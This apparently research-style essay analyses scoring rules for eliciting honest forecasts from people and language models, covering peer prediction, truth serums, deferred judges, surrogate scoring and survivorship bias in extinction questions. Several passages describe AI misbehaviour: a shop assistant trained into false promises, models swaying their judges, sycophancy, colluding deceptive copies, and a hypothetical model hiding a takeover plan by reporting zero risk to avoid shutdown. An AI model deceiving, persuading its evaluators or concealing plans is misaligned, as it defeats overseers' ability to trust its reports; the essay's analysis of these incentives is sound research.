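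Honesty is an equilibrium because people's own views are evidence about what others think. Someone who holds an opinion will expect it to be more common than other people expect, so she should expect it to turn out surprisingly common. The argument requires a large group of honest respondents who started from the same beliefs and differ only in what they learned afterwards. It doesn't require a correct answer, so the method can also be used for value judgements, where it rewards people for stating their real opinion, whatever its merits.

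Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a large group can't raise its average information score by agreeing to answer dishonestly. But when α = 1, the scores within a group always add up to zero. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, they all score zero, which is also the average score in an honest group. On a yes/no question, a group also scores exactly the same as an honest one if everyone reports the opposite of what they believe and predicts the others' answers accordingly.

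### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues propose a simpler method called reciprocal scoring. The organiser divides good forecasters into two teams and pays each forecaster according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. This is the proxy scoring described earlier, with that median as the proxy, and it rewards a forecaster for honesty only if she expects the median to match her own belief.

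In one example, three forecasters are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Agreeing on any of these answers is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. If everyone knows that one forecaster always does the serious modelling, and they all expect such modelling to lead to the same number, 500 million is the only equilibrium left.

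Scoring forecasters against each other's reports gives even hard-working ones a reason to ignore some of what they know. Suppose a published estimate puts the deaths from an epidemic at 200,000, and a forecaster's own evidence points to 300,000. If both deserve equal weight, she believes 250,000. But the team she is scored against hasn't seen her evidence. She expects their evidence to point to 250,000 on average, and if they combine it honestly with the published figure, their median will be about 225,000, so that is her best report. If she expects them to make the same adjustment, she should go lower still, and the adjustments end only when everyone reports 200,000.

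Karger and colleagues leave this problem out of their formal model by assuming that forecasters start with no shared information. But they recognise that a forecaster may ignore evidence she thinks the other team lacks, and they recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%.

Their first experiment used ten questions with real outcomes, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices on 30 June 2021. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, another for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group was told prizes would be random. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better. The first measure uses only people's central estimates, and the second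 also uses the ranges they gave.

| Group | People | Central estimates | Whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring by outcomes on the first measure and slightly worse on the second (p = 0.03). However, the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on real outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that people will work hard to predict a panel that is trying to be accurate, but not what happens when both sides have only each other to predict, as on a question that never resolves.

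The second experiment did test this. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many American COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83. They thought a combination of a mask mandate, mask distribution and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives, more than 40,000 in 2020.

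Agreement between the teams isn't strong evidence that they were right, because both could read the same research. On the questions that resolved, the forecasts were much too low. The combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was about 379,000. For 2021 the forecast was about 110,000, and there had already been 317,000 deaths by the end of September. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by an average of 15%.

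The rankings partly matched later research, although the forecasters rated stay-at-home orders more highly than several studies did. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15* adds that a match wouldn't be very impressive, since forecasters could find the best published paper and repeat its results. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes using the method for forecasts of existential risk.

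### Peer methods for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to written answers. Several models answer a question, and another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is

ln P(first answer, given second answer) − ln P(first answer).

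An answer therefore scores well if it helps predict what other models say. Honesty is an equilibrium if all the models and the expert start from the same beliefs, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. If their beliefs differ, the result holds approximately for large, varied groups.

To test the method as a training reward, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. Four copies of a Llama model, one of them instructed to deceive, then answered questions from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects. A model with only 135 million parameters served as the expert. Training on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than rewards from an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters. The same training had little effect on models that hadn't first learned to deceive,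 so the experiment shows that it can repair deliberate damage, but not that it makes a normal model more truthful.

The method's success also depended on the subject. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 across mathematics topics, but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. A stronger expert could make the scores less reliable. The correlation between scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. An ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. Peer prediction therefore seems most useful when the available judges are much weaker than the models they judge.

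Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceivers among the four copies. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher than deceptive ones when one copy deceived, but lower when two or three did. A smaller expert was harder to mislead. The proof covers a model that lies alone, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover collusion.

Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to train models to be less sycophantic. For each true/false question, they sampled 64 answers from SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, after a user had stated an opinion. Each answer came with a prediction of how many people would say "true". They scored the 64 answers against one another and used the scores as the reward in GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, without using the correct answers. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an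 opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy when the user stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%.

Three of four other small models did not improve significantly on the same test. The fourth learned to give one answer to everything, so the researchers had to go back to an earlier version, which they chose by checking its answers against the truth. SmolLM3 did the same when they rewarded only the information score. Rewarding only the predictions worked nearly as well as the full method, although that part of the score doesn't depend on the answer, so the theory can't explain the whole effect. Training on examples with known answers did slightly better with about an eightieth of the computing.

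### Can copies of one model be each other's peers?

Both experiments used copies of a single model as peers. These methods require peers who start from the same beliefs, and copies meet that condition better than any group of people. But copies also make the same mistakes. For each question that DeepSeek or Sonnet had answered wrongly, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) sampled three more answers from the same model. All three repeated the mistake on four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

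When copies of a model share a false belief, their honest answers are false, and scoring them against each other cannot correct the error. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward would preserve such errors. The reward may also fail to secure honesty. If a model is sure of something, all 64 samples may give the same honest answer and predict that the rest will too, and they would all score zero, just as they would if they all told the same lie and predicted that. GRPO then has nothing to reinforce, so the outcome depends on how the model behaved before training. Mytsyk and colleagues rely on the model starting out mostly honest.

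Language models also seem to lack the informed minority that made the Philadelphia example work. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues collected 25 answers per question from each of five open models and tried several ways of combining them, including choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one more common than the models had predicted. No method reliably beat a single answer. On 35 very hard questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The models predicted one another's answers better than they identified the truth, which is a serious weakness when their rewards depend on predicting one another.

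Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why variety has a limited effect. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

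p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both accept 4% of them when their errors are independent, 9.8% when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, and 8.2% when it is 0.26. Using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations, Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.36 for pairs from the same developer's family of models and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The measured rates of shared error were 9.8% and 8.9%, respectively. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

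Agreement between different models is more informative when there are many ways to be wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) chose among 12 answers from one model by checking which ones other models agreed with. On one benchmark, this method was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for choosing the model's own most common answer. Models that make independent errors in a calculation usually reach different wrong numbers, so a match suggests that both are right. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so models that get it wrong always agree.

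Developers can catch some shared errors without knowing the truth by asking models about opposite claims, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If two models each accept both claims, both have accepted the same false claim. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of written answers, this method exposed 30% to 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. It missed the rest because both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which made their wrong answers consistent.

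## Leaving the verdict to later experts or stronger models

Copies of one model can't correct a mistake they all make, but a better judge might. *Deferred evaluation* means storing a model's report now and scoring it after a judge with more evidence, time or ability has ruled on the question. The judge could be an expert panel in twenty years or next year's model.

At least one public question already leaves its verdict to later experts. *If humanity survives this century, what alpha will we retroactively assign*, on the prediction-market website Manifold, closes in 2100. A panel of experts will then estimate the chance humanity had, on 1 January 2024, of surviving until 2100. Nobody will ever observe that chance, so the experts' estimate is the only possible answer.

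### What a future verdict rewards

If the judge gives a probability v and the report r earns −(r − v)², then v is a proxy of the kind that Witkowski and colleagues studied. The reporter therefore does best by reporting the verdict it expects on average, which equals its own credence only if it expects the judge to be unbiased.

A judge can move a long way from the reporter's view and still be unbiased. Suppose a model's credence that the bridge's buried weld has a crack is 0.6, and a later judge with the same evidence also gets to scan it. As before, the scan shows a crack in 80% of cracked welds and 10% of sound ones. The scan therefore has a 0.52 probability, by the model's estimate, of showing a crack, which would raise the judge's credence to 0.92. If it shows no crack, his credence would fall to 0.25. The probability-weighted average of the two is 0.60, so the model does best to report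 0.6 even though the judge will certainly disagree with it.

Now suppose the model's credence is 0.6 because it has read a welder's complaint that the judge will never see. The judge starts from the usual rate of one cracked weld in ten, and the same scan moves his credence to 0.47 or 0.02, depending on the result. The model expects an average verdict of 0.26, so it scores best by reporting 0.26 and hiding most of what it knows, even though the judge has better equipment than it did. For honest reports to score best, a later judge generally needs the reporter's evidence as well as his own.

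Many judges will give a plain "true" or "false". Take one who says "true" for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. A model with credence 0.6 expects him to say "true" with probability

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66,

and under any strictly proper rule its best report is 0.66. For a credence of p, the best report is 0.3 + 0.6p. A model that is certain a claim is false should report 0.3, and one that is certain it is true should report 0.9. Training on many such verdicts rewards a model for becoming an evaluation simulator, which reports what its judge would conclude and not what it believes itself.

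### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

If the developer knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, she can undo the distortion. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, adapt a method from machine learning with mislabelled data. Let e₁ be the share of true claims that the judge calls false (0.1 here) and e₀ the share of false claims that he calls true (0.3). Starting from any strictly proper rule S, the developer pays

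[(1 − e₀) × S(r, 1) − e₁ × S(r, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if he says "true", and

[(1 − e₁) × S(r, 0) − e₀ × S(r, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if he says "false".

When the claim is true, these payments average exactly S(r, 1) over the judge's possible verdicts, and when it is false they average S(r, 0). On average, then, the model gets the score it would have got from the facts. Here are the sign-reversed Brier scores for a model with credence 0.6:

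| Report | Uncorrected average | Corrected, judge says "true" | Corrected, judge says "false" | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.228 | −0.127 | −0.460 | −0.240 |
| 0.66 | −0.224 | −0.062 | −0.596 | −0.244 |

The correction makes 0.60 score better than 0.66 instead of worse. Unlike a proxy rule, this *surrogate scoring rule* works with a biased judge, as long as the developer knows the bias.

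The formula makes the scores noisier. Dividing by 1 − e₀ − e₁, which is 0.6 here, puts the scores for the two verdicts 1.7 times as far apart. If the judge said "true" for 60% of true claims and 50% of false ones, they would be ten times as far apart, and the developer would need roughly a hundred times as many questions to average out the noise. If he says "true" equally often for true and false claims, his verdicts contain no information, and the formula is undefined because it divides by zero.

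A wrong correction can be worse than none. If the model's credence is 0.6 and the developer believes the judge accepts only 10% of false claims when he really accepts 30%, the model's best report is 0.70, compared with 0.66 without correction. Correcting for an average error rate can also distort reports. If the judge accepts 10% of false claims about engineering and 50% of false claims about history, correcting both subjects for the average of 30% makes the best report 0.47 in engineering and 0.73 in history, though the model's credence is 0.6 in each.

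A developer can test the judge on questions with known answers, but these are usually easier, so the error rates measured on them may not apply to the rest. Liu and Chen show that a developer can instead estimate the rates from how often several judges agree. Suppose 60% of the claims are true and every judge has the error rates above. One judge says "true" 66% of the time, two judges both say it 52.2% of the time, and three all say it 44.8% of the time. From these three percentages, the developer can work out the two error rates and the share of true claims, provided the developer also knows whether most of the claims are true. Without that knowledge, the developer couldn't rule out that only 40% of the claims were true and the judges called most truths false and most falsehoods true, which would produce the same percentages.

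Liu and Chen tested the method on seven sets of human judgements and on data from a forecasting competition, and its scores came close to those based on real outcomes. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes another trial of the method, on forecasts of whether published scientific claims would hold up when other researchers repeated the work.

The method assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent, given whether a claim is true. If three judges always make the same mistakes, all three label the same 66% of claims true, and the equations imply that 66% of the claims are true and the judges are never wrong. The correction then does nothing, and the model's best report is 0.66 again. Judges from a single family of language models could easily come close to making the same mistakes, since they learn from much of the same text. A later judge may even have trained on text that the earlier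 model wrote.

### Chains of forecasts

A verdict in 2100 is not much of an incentive today. One way to shorten the wait is to score each forecast against the next one. In 2026 a group of forecasters gives the chance of a nuclear war by 2100. Five years later an organiser scores them against the forecast that a new group makes in 2031, scores that group against the forecast of 2036, and so on. Only the fifteenth group, in 2096, has to face the actual outcome. (If a war breaks out earlier, the organiser can use that instead.)

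The reasoning about the weld scan applies at every link. If each group expects the next to be honest, to have all of its evidence and to interpret that evidence as it would, then the forecast it expects on average from the next group in five years equals its own current credence. This divides a long question into a series of short ones, so nobody has to wait more than five years for a score.

Predictable errors add up along the chain. Suppose each group reports one percentage point more than it expects the next group to report, perhaps because alarming forecasts get more attention, and everyone knows this. The last group's report is then one point too high, the previous group's is two points too high, and so on back to the forecasters of 2026, who report fifteen points above their credence. Unpredictable errors do much less harm because the 2026 group can't anticipate them, so they add noise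 to its score without changing its best report.

A pull towards the conventional view can do more damage than a constant bias. Suppose the conventional figure is 5%, and each report's authors take the figure they expect the next report to give and move it a tenth of the way towards 5%. After fifteen reports, only about a fifth of any disagreement with convention is left (0.9^15 ≈ 0.21), so a forecaster in 2026 with a credence of 30% would report about 10%.

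Only the last link ties the chain to the facts. If a question never resolves, every group could report 5% forever, each correctly expecting the next to do the same. Reciprocal scoring has the same weakness.

### Feedback after the consequences

A judge may not need decades of hindsight. In the simulated shop described at the start, an assistant learned to make false promises because the customer rated it before finding out what he had bought. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried collecting the rating afterwards. They trained one version of their small Llama models on ratings given at the end of the conversation. For the other version, a simulated customer decided whether to buy, learned whether the product had the feature he wanted, and then rated the assistant. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the outcome.

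The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one assistant or the other. The benefit in the table is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for finding the cheapest suitable one.

| Assistant trained on | Rating before outcome (1–5) | Rating after outcome (1–5) | Benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
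| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally before they knew the outcome, so the developer could not have told them apart from immediate ratings, however carefully collected. Hindsight training also seems to have helped outside the shop setting. On TrustLLM, a general set of tests, the model's average score for avoiding made-up information rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight training and fell to 0.43 with ordinary training.

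Simulated outcomes can work because the simulator doesn't take the assistant's promises into account. Telling a customer that a television has 8K resolution raises his hopes but doesn't improve the simulated television. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the simulation is inaccurate. They are right about the incentive to deceive the customer, but a model could still learn the simulator's regular mistakes, just as it could learn a resolver's.

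The shop was also an easy case, because a list of product features settled whether the customer got what he needed. Even there, only some customers got hindsight, because the customer's choice determined which of the assistant's claims anyone checked. In the study with real people, those who bought nothing learned nothing more, so an assistant that wrongly said no television had 8K resolution would never have been found out. The adviser who talks down project A escapes checking in the same way.

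RLHS rewards satisfaction rather than calibrated probabilities, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. Its evidence is about timing and is fairly strong.

### Persuasion and missing records

A later judge who reads the model's whole argument is in a weaker position than the simulator in the shop. If a persuasive argument leads the earlier judge to accept 60% of false claims instead of 30%, the chance of a "true" verdict at a credence of 0.6 rises from 0.66 to 0.78. The model's best report rises with it, and its expected Brier loss falls from 0.224 to 0.172 because the verdict is easier to predict. A proper score against a judge's verdict therefore rewards the model for swaying the judge, much as the bridge forecaster gained by influencing the contractor. Correcting for the judge's old error rates moves the best report even further from the model's credence, to 0.80.

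Stronger judges may have to evaluate models that are also better at persuading them. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, not a measurement, but it is the skill that would matter for persuading a judge.

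The simplest defence is to withhold the report from the judge, as *Future-as-Label* did with its resolver. But the judge still needs the model's evidence, or he ends up like the one who never saw the welder's complaint. The developer could store the documents for him and leave out the model's argument. If the model chooses which documents to store, however, it can sway the judge through its selection, so it would be safer to save everything the model had access to, including what it didn't cite.

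Records also disappear. If the owner of the bridge throws away the inspection files after a few years, a judge in 2046 may have less evidence than the model had in 2026. The judge could decline to rule, but this biases the sample if some answers leave less evidence than others. For example, if the owner destroys the files on cracked welds and keeps the rest, nearly all the welds in the training set will be sound.

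### Stronger models don't always judge better

Using a later model as the judge assumes that models' judgement improves along with their other abilities. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this assumption on choosing between proposals for AI safety research, a task for which developers want a good judge. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience each scored proposals alone, from a set of 135 written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that the same researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence in both scores.

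Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general tasks at the time. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance.

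Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, although the researchers' rubric, which was included in their instructions, discouraged focusing on this. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs.

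More reasoning didn't reliably help. Fable 5 rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, but no other model improved at both comparing pairs and scoring proposals one at a time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did well on general tests but badly here, so general ability evidently doesn't guarantee this kind of judgement. That is a problem for anyone planning to wait for a stronger judge. A judge who is right 60% of the time, whichever answer is correct, would need roughly 25 times as many questions as a perfect judge to give an equally reliable corrected score, while one who is right 77% of the time would need three or four times as many.

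*TASTE*'s comparison of models with humans is less clear than it looks. On LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgements with each other, while the models hadn't. One of the authors agreed that "pairs of researchers, after a discussion stage" would be a fairer description of what beat the models. Another commenter estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web.

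The human results are also discouraging for plans that rely on expert panels. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Baig and colleagues reached 77% only by discarding the cases where people were unsure or saw little difference. Agreement also doesn't show that the researchers were right, because nobody knows which proposals would have led to good research. A model with better judgement than the researchers could therefore have scored badly.

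### What gets easier with time

The judges in TASTE rated proposals for research that nobody had done, so they had no results to look at. A judge in 2030 could look at the results of any proposals that somebody has carried out by then. The benchmark is therefore good evidence against relying on a stronger judge, but weak evidence against relying on a later one.

AI systems already do much better at safety research when they can measure the result. In another study from Anthropic, AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten well-understood failures in language models. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Questions that now depend on taste can become measurable later, because once someone has tried a method, judging it may only require reading the test results.

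Some benchmarks already use later evidence to judge what models produce. *Proof of Time* gives most models evidence up to January 2025, asks them for judgements about science and takes the correct answers from records collected later. It includes forecasts of the next year's best benchmark results, which are not scored until new results come out. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the human work but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

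The later record has its own biases. A brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would score badly on *IdeaTaste*, because the benchmark rewards resemblance to what people went on to do. *TastyBench* measured research quality by how quickly papers gathered citations, which its creators suspect is a flawed substitute. Citations partly follow fashion, so a model rewarded for predicting them would also learn to predict fashion.

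Knowing the outcome can also make a judge unfair. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes a test in which a Claude model was shown how a project had turned out, then decided whether a human researcher or another model, Claude Mythos, had suggested the better next step. It preferred Mythos's suggestion 60% of the time. But the test apparently started from points just before a detour in the project, where the human's choice was likely to look bad. A judge with hindsight can mistake a reasonable gamble that failed for poor judgement. When probability forecasts are scored, this kind of luck averages out over many questions, but a judge who always blames people for failed gambles adds a bias that does not average out.

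For some questions, waiting brings no relevant evidence. By 2046 the town will know how much traffic the bridge carries and what it cost to maintain, and that may settle part of the argument over whether the bridge was worth cutting down a wood. The rest depends on how much people value a wood. If the townspeople care more about trees in 2046 than in 2026, a model that predicts this change will score best by reporting the opinion it predicts for 2046, even if its own assessment of the bridge is different.

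## Events after which nobody is left to keep score

If humans go extinct by 2046, nobody will be left to record the outcome or reward the forecaster. Under an ordinary proper scoring rule, a forecaster therefore does best by reporting a zero probability of extinction, whatever they believe.

### Why zero becomes the best report

Suppose an organiser asks a forecaster how likely human extinction is by 2100. He promises her a score of 1 − (r − x)², where r is her report and x is 1 if extinction happens and 0 if it doesn't. Her credence is 0.1. If extinction happens she gets nothing, so her expected score is

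0.9 × (1 − r²).

An honest report of 0.1 earns her 0.891 on average, but a report of 0 earns 0.9. Reporting 0 would still be best for her if her credence were 0.99.

Suppose the organiser could somehow give her a fixed score c if extinction happened. Her expected score would be 0.1c + 0.9(1 − r²), which is still highest at r = 0 because her report doesn't affect the first term. Switching to another strictly proper rule doesn't help, because all such rules give their highest score to a report of 0 when the event doesn't happen. An honest report can maximise her expected score only if her score in the extinction case depends on what she reported.

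Extinction is the extreme case of a wider problem. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that a strictly proper rule stops rewarding honesty when a forecaster cares more about her score after one outcome than after the other. Let w be the value to her of a point earned if the event happens, relative to a point earned if it doesn't. With credence p, her best report is

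wp / (wp + 1 − p).

For extinction, w is 0, so the best report is also 0. If she cared half as much about her score after the event as without it, she would report a credence of 0.1 as 0.053.

Hoga and Lehmann focus mainly on impatience, which can push reports the other way. A forecaster who predicts a huge volcanic eruption within 20 years can collect her score as soon as the volcano erupts, but if it doesn't, she must wait the full 20 years. If that makes the score after an eruption worth twice as much to her as the score after no eruption, her best report is 0.18 when her credence is 0.1. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence in forecasting data from Metaculus that people respond to this incentive.

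*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) analyses what happens when people check forecasts only after a disaster. Someone who predicts a crash every year will then look brilliant. Extinction creates the opposite problem, because people can check forecasts of it only if it doesn't happen.

### What survivors can't record

The same gap affects training data. Every past question has an answer because somebody survived to record it. Past questions about human extinction all resolved No, so a model trained on them earns the most reward by answering 0. Early-resolving questions cause the same kind of bias, but here a developer can't correct it by giving Yes answers extra weight, because there are none.

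Twenty yearly questions that all resolve No would normally be evidence against a 10% annual risk of such an event, because at that rate twenty Noes in a row have only a 12% chance. But anyone still alive to count the answers will find twenty Noes. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors should therefore discount their record. Some argue against it because survival is itself more likely if the risk is low. The reward doesn't depend on who is right, because the training set contains the same twenty Noes either way.

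Events that merely make extinction more likely will also look rarer than they are. Imagine 100 possible histories, ten of which include a nuclear war. If half of those wars kill everyone, people survive in 95 histories, and only five of these include a war. The true chance of war was 10%, but war appears in 5.3% of the histories with survivors.

An ordinary calibration check wouldn't detect this. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends such checks because sorting forecasts by outcome biases the evaluation, but survivors would find a forecast of 5.3% perfectly calibrated on average and a forecast of 10% too high.

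### Do market prices have a survival bias?

A trader who buys "No" on human extinction can never lose money that he is alive to miss, so the price of such a contract says almost nothing about the risk. The same reasoning applies more weakly to contracts on other events. Let E be the event and X be extinction before the contract pays. If traders ignore losses in worlds where they are dead, they will value a $1 contract on E at

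P(E) × [1 − P(X given E)] / [1 − P(X)].

The price of a contract on an event E should be the probability of E given survival. Suppose a treaty on AI has a 50% chance of passing, and the risk of extinction before the contract pays is 5% with the treaty and 15% without it. The contract should trade at about 53 cents, not 50. A developer who uses market prices as evidence, or as a proxy for outcomes, would pass this bias on to her model. Comparing the prices with resolved questions wouldn't expose the bias, because survivors' records share it.

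There are several objections to this argument, and together they make the effect hard to find in practice:

- Most contracts last less than a year. If the risk of extinction this year is 3%, and an invasion of Taiwan would cut it to 0.2% by disrupting AI chip production, a contract on the invasion should rise only from 9 cents to 9.3.
- Only extinction before the payout counts. A treaty that prevents a disaster in 2040 doesn't affect the value of a contract that pays in 2027.
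- The direction is often unclear. Governments might sign a treaty because the danger is growing, in which case its passage would be a bad sign.
- Many traders think the risk is negligible, and their bets influence the price too.

A trader who expects to die soon might also prefer to spend his money now. But this makes "Yes" and "No" contracts less attractive in the same proportion, so it doesn't remove the bias.

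### When the scorer closes and the world goes on

Scoring can also stop for less dramatic reasons, such as a developer going bankrupt, a prediction market shutting down, or a training run ending before the questions resolve. This weakens the incentive to report honestly, but it distorts the incentive only if scoring is more likely to stop under one outcome than another.

Suppose a model gives a financial crisis a 30% chance. Its developer has a 50% chance of surviving a crisis and a 90% chance of surviving without one. The probability that a crisis happens and the developer survives to score the report is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The probability that no crisis happens and the developer survives is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The report with the highest expected score is 0.15/0.78, or about 19%. If the question is whether the developer will close, that report is 0, as it is for extinction.

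In these cases somebody is left to do the scoring, so the developer can store the forecasts with another organisation and set aside money for it to score them. That protects a human forecaster's incentives. A model whose training run has ended can't learn from the late scores, but another developer could use them to train a successor.

### When the reporter can end the scoring

The choice of zero point matters if a model can influence whether scoring continues. Otherwise, it normally makes no difference whether a developer uses −(r − x)² or 1 − (r − x)². Suppose a model expects to answer 1,000 more questions with an average Brier loss of 0.2. Under the first formula, its expected total is −200, which it could raise to 0 by ending the scoring. Under the second, its expected total is 800, and ending the scoring would reduce that to 0.

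This matters only for a model that plans ahead to maximise its total score. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which cancels any constant added to every score. It also normally treats each question separately, so it doesn't directly train a model to take later questions into account. Still, the developer loses nothing by using positive scores.

Proper scoring rules don't solve the problem of a model that wants a catastrophe for reasons other than its score. Suppose a model is planning a takeover that would leave nobody to score it, gives the plan a 10% chance of success, and is asked how likely such a takeover is. If it reports 0, it gets a perfect score if the takeover fails and no score if it succeeds. An honest 10% would score slightly worse after a failure and might also prompt people to shut the model down.

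Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes compensating experts for their stake in the decision that their forecast will influence. As with the adviser who prefers one project, the developer would need to know the size of that stake, and a model that is hiding its plans has a strong reason to hide its stake too.

### Paying in advance

Someone who predicts the end of the world can still benefit from betting on it if the other side pays in advance. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could kill everyone (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that its makers failed to align with human values has ended the world before 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface at that point.

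Ignoring interest, someone with credence p in the catastrophe gains $100 for certain and expects to repay 200 × (1 − p). He breaks even at p = 0.5, so accepting the bet suggests a credence above 50%. Interest over the 13 years lowers that threshold considerably. If money earns 2% a year above inflation, $200 in 2030 is worth about $155 in 2017, and the break-even credence falls to 35%. At 5.5% it falls to zero, and the bet is a loan at the market rate. Caplan described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

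Readers of his post raised other problems. The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, apart from its value as a public statement. Another reader pointed out that Caplan also risked Yudkowsky not paying. Yudkowsky replied that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he was trying to exploit Caplan's luck to save the world. Yudkowsky also warned against reading a strong view into the bet, so it is poor evidence of the probability he assigned.

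*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet on the same terms. Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Because the money doubles in less than four years, interest matters much less than in the first bet, and the break-even credence at 2% interest is about 46%. Caplan adds that people who really expected doom would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and that he has never met one who claimed to. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone with a credence of 30% still expects to have to repay his debts, and lenders limit how much he can borrow.

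With larger bets, the lender wants security for the repayment, but a borrower who has to set aside $200 to guarantee it hasn't gained $100 to spend. Without security, the lender relies on the borrower's honesty and future income.

A single bet also shows only which side of a threshold someone is on. But advance payment can turn any proper rule into one that works for extinction. The organiser pays what the report would earn if extinction happened, then settles the difference if it doesn't. For the score at the start of this section, he pays

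2r − r² now, and 1 − 2r on survival.

If the second amount is negative, the forecaster pays him. A report of 0.1 earns her 0.19 now and 0.80 later. If her credence is 0.1, that is worth 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.91, so the honest report is again worth more than a report of 0, which is worth 0.90. This assumes that she values money now and later equally and that both sides keep their promises.

This scheme doesn't carry over to training a model. The first payment is highest at r = 1, so a model trained on it alone would learn to report that doom is certain. Once the developer adds the second payment after the deadline, the total is 1 − r², which teaches the model to report 0. The forecaster is honest because she weighs the possibility that she survives against the possibility that she doesn't. A training algorithm responds only to rewards that have arrived, and by the deadline they have all come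 from a world that survived. Advance payment could work only on a model that already cares about its future rewards and considers both outcomes.

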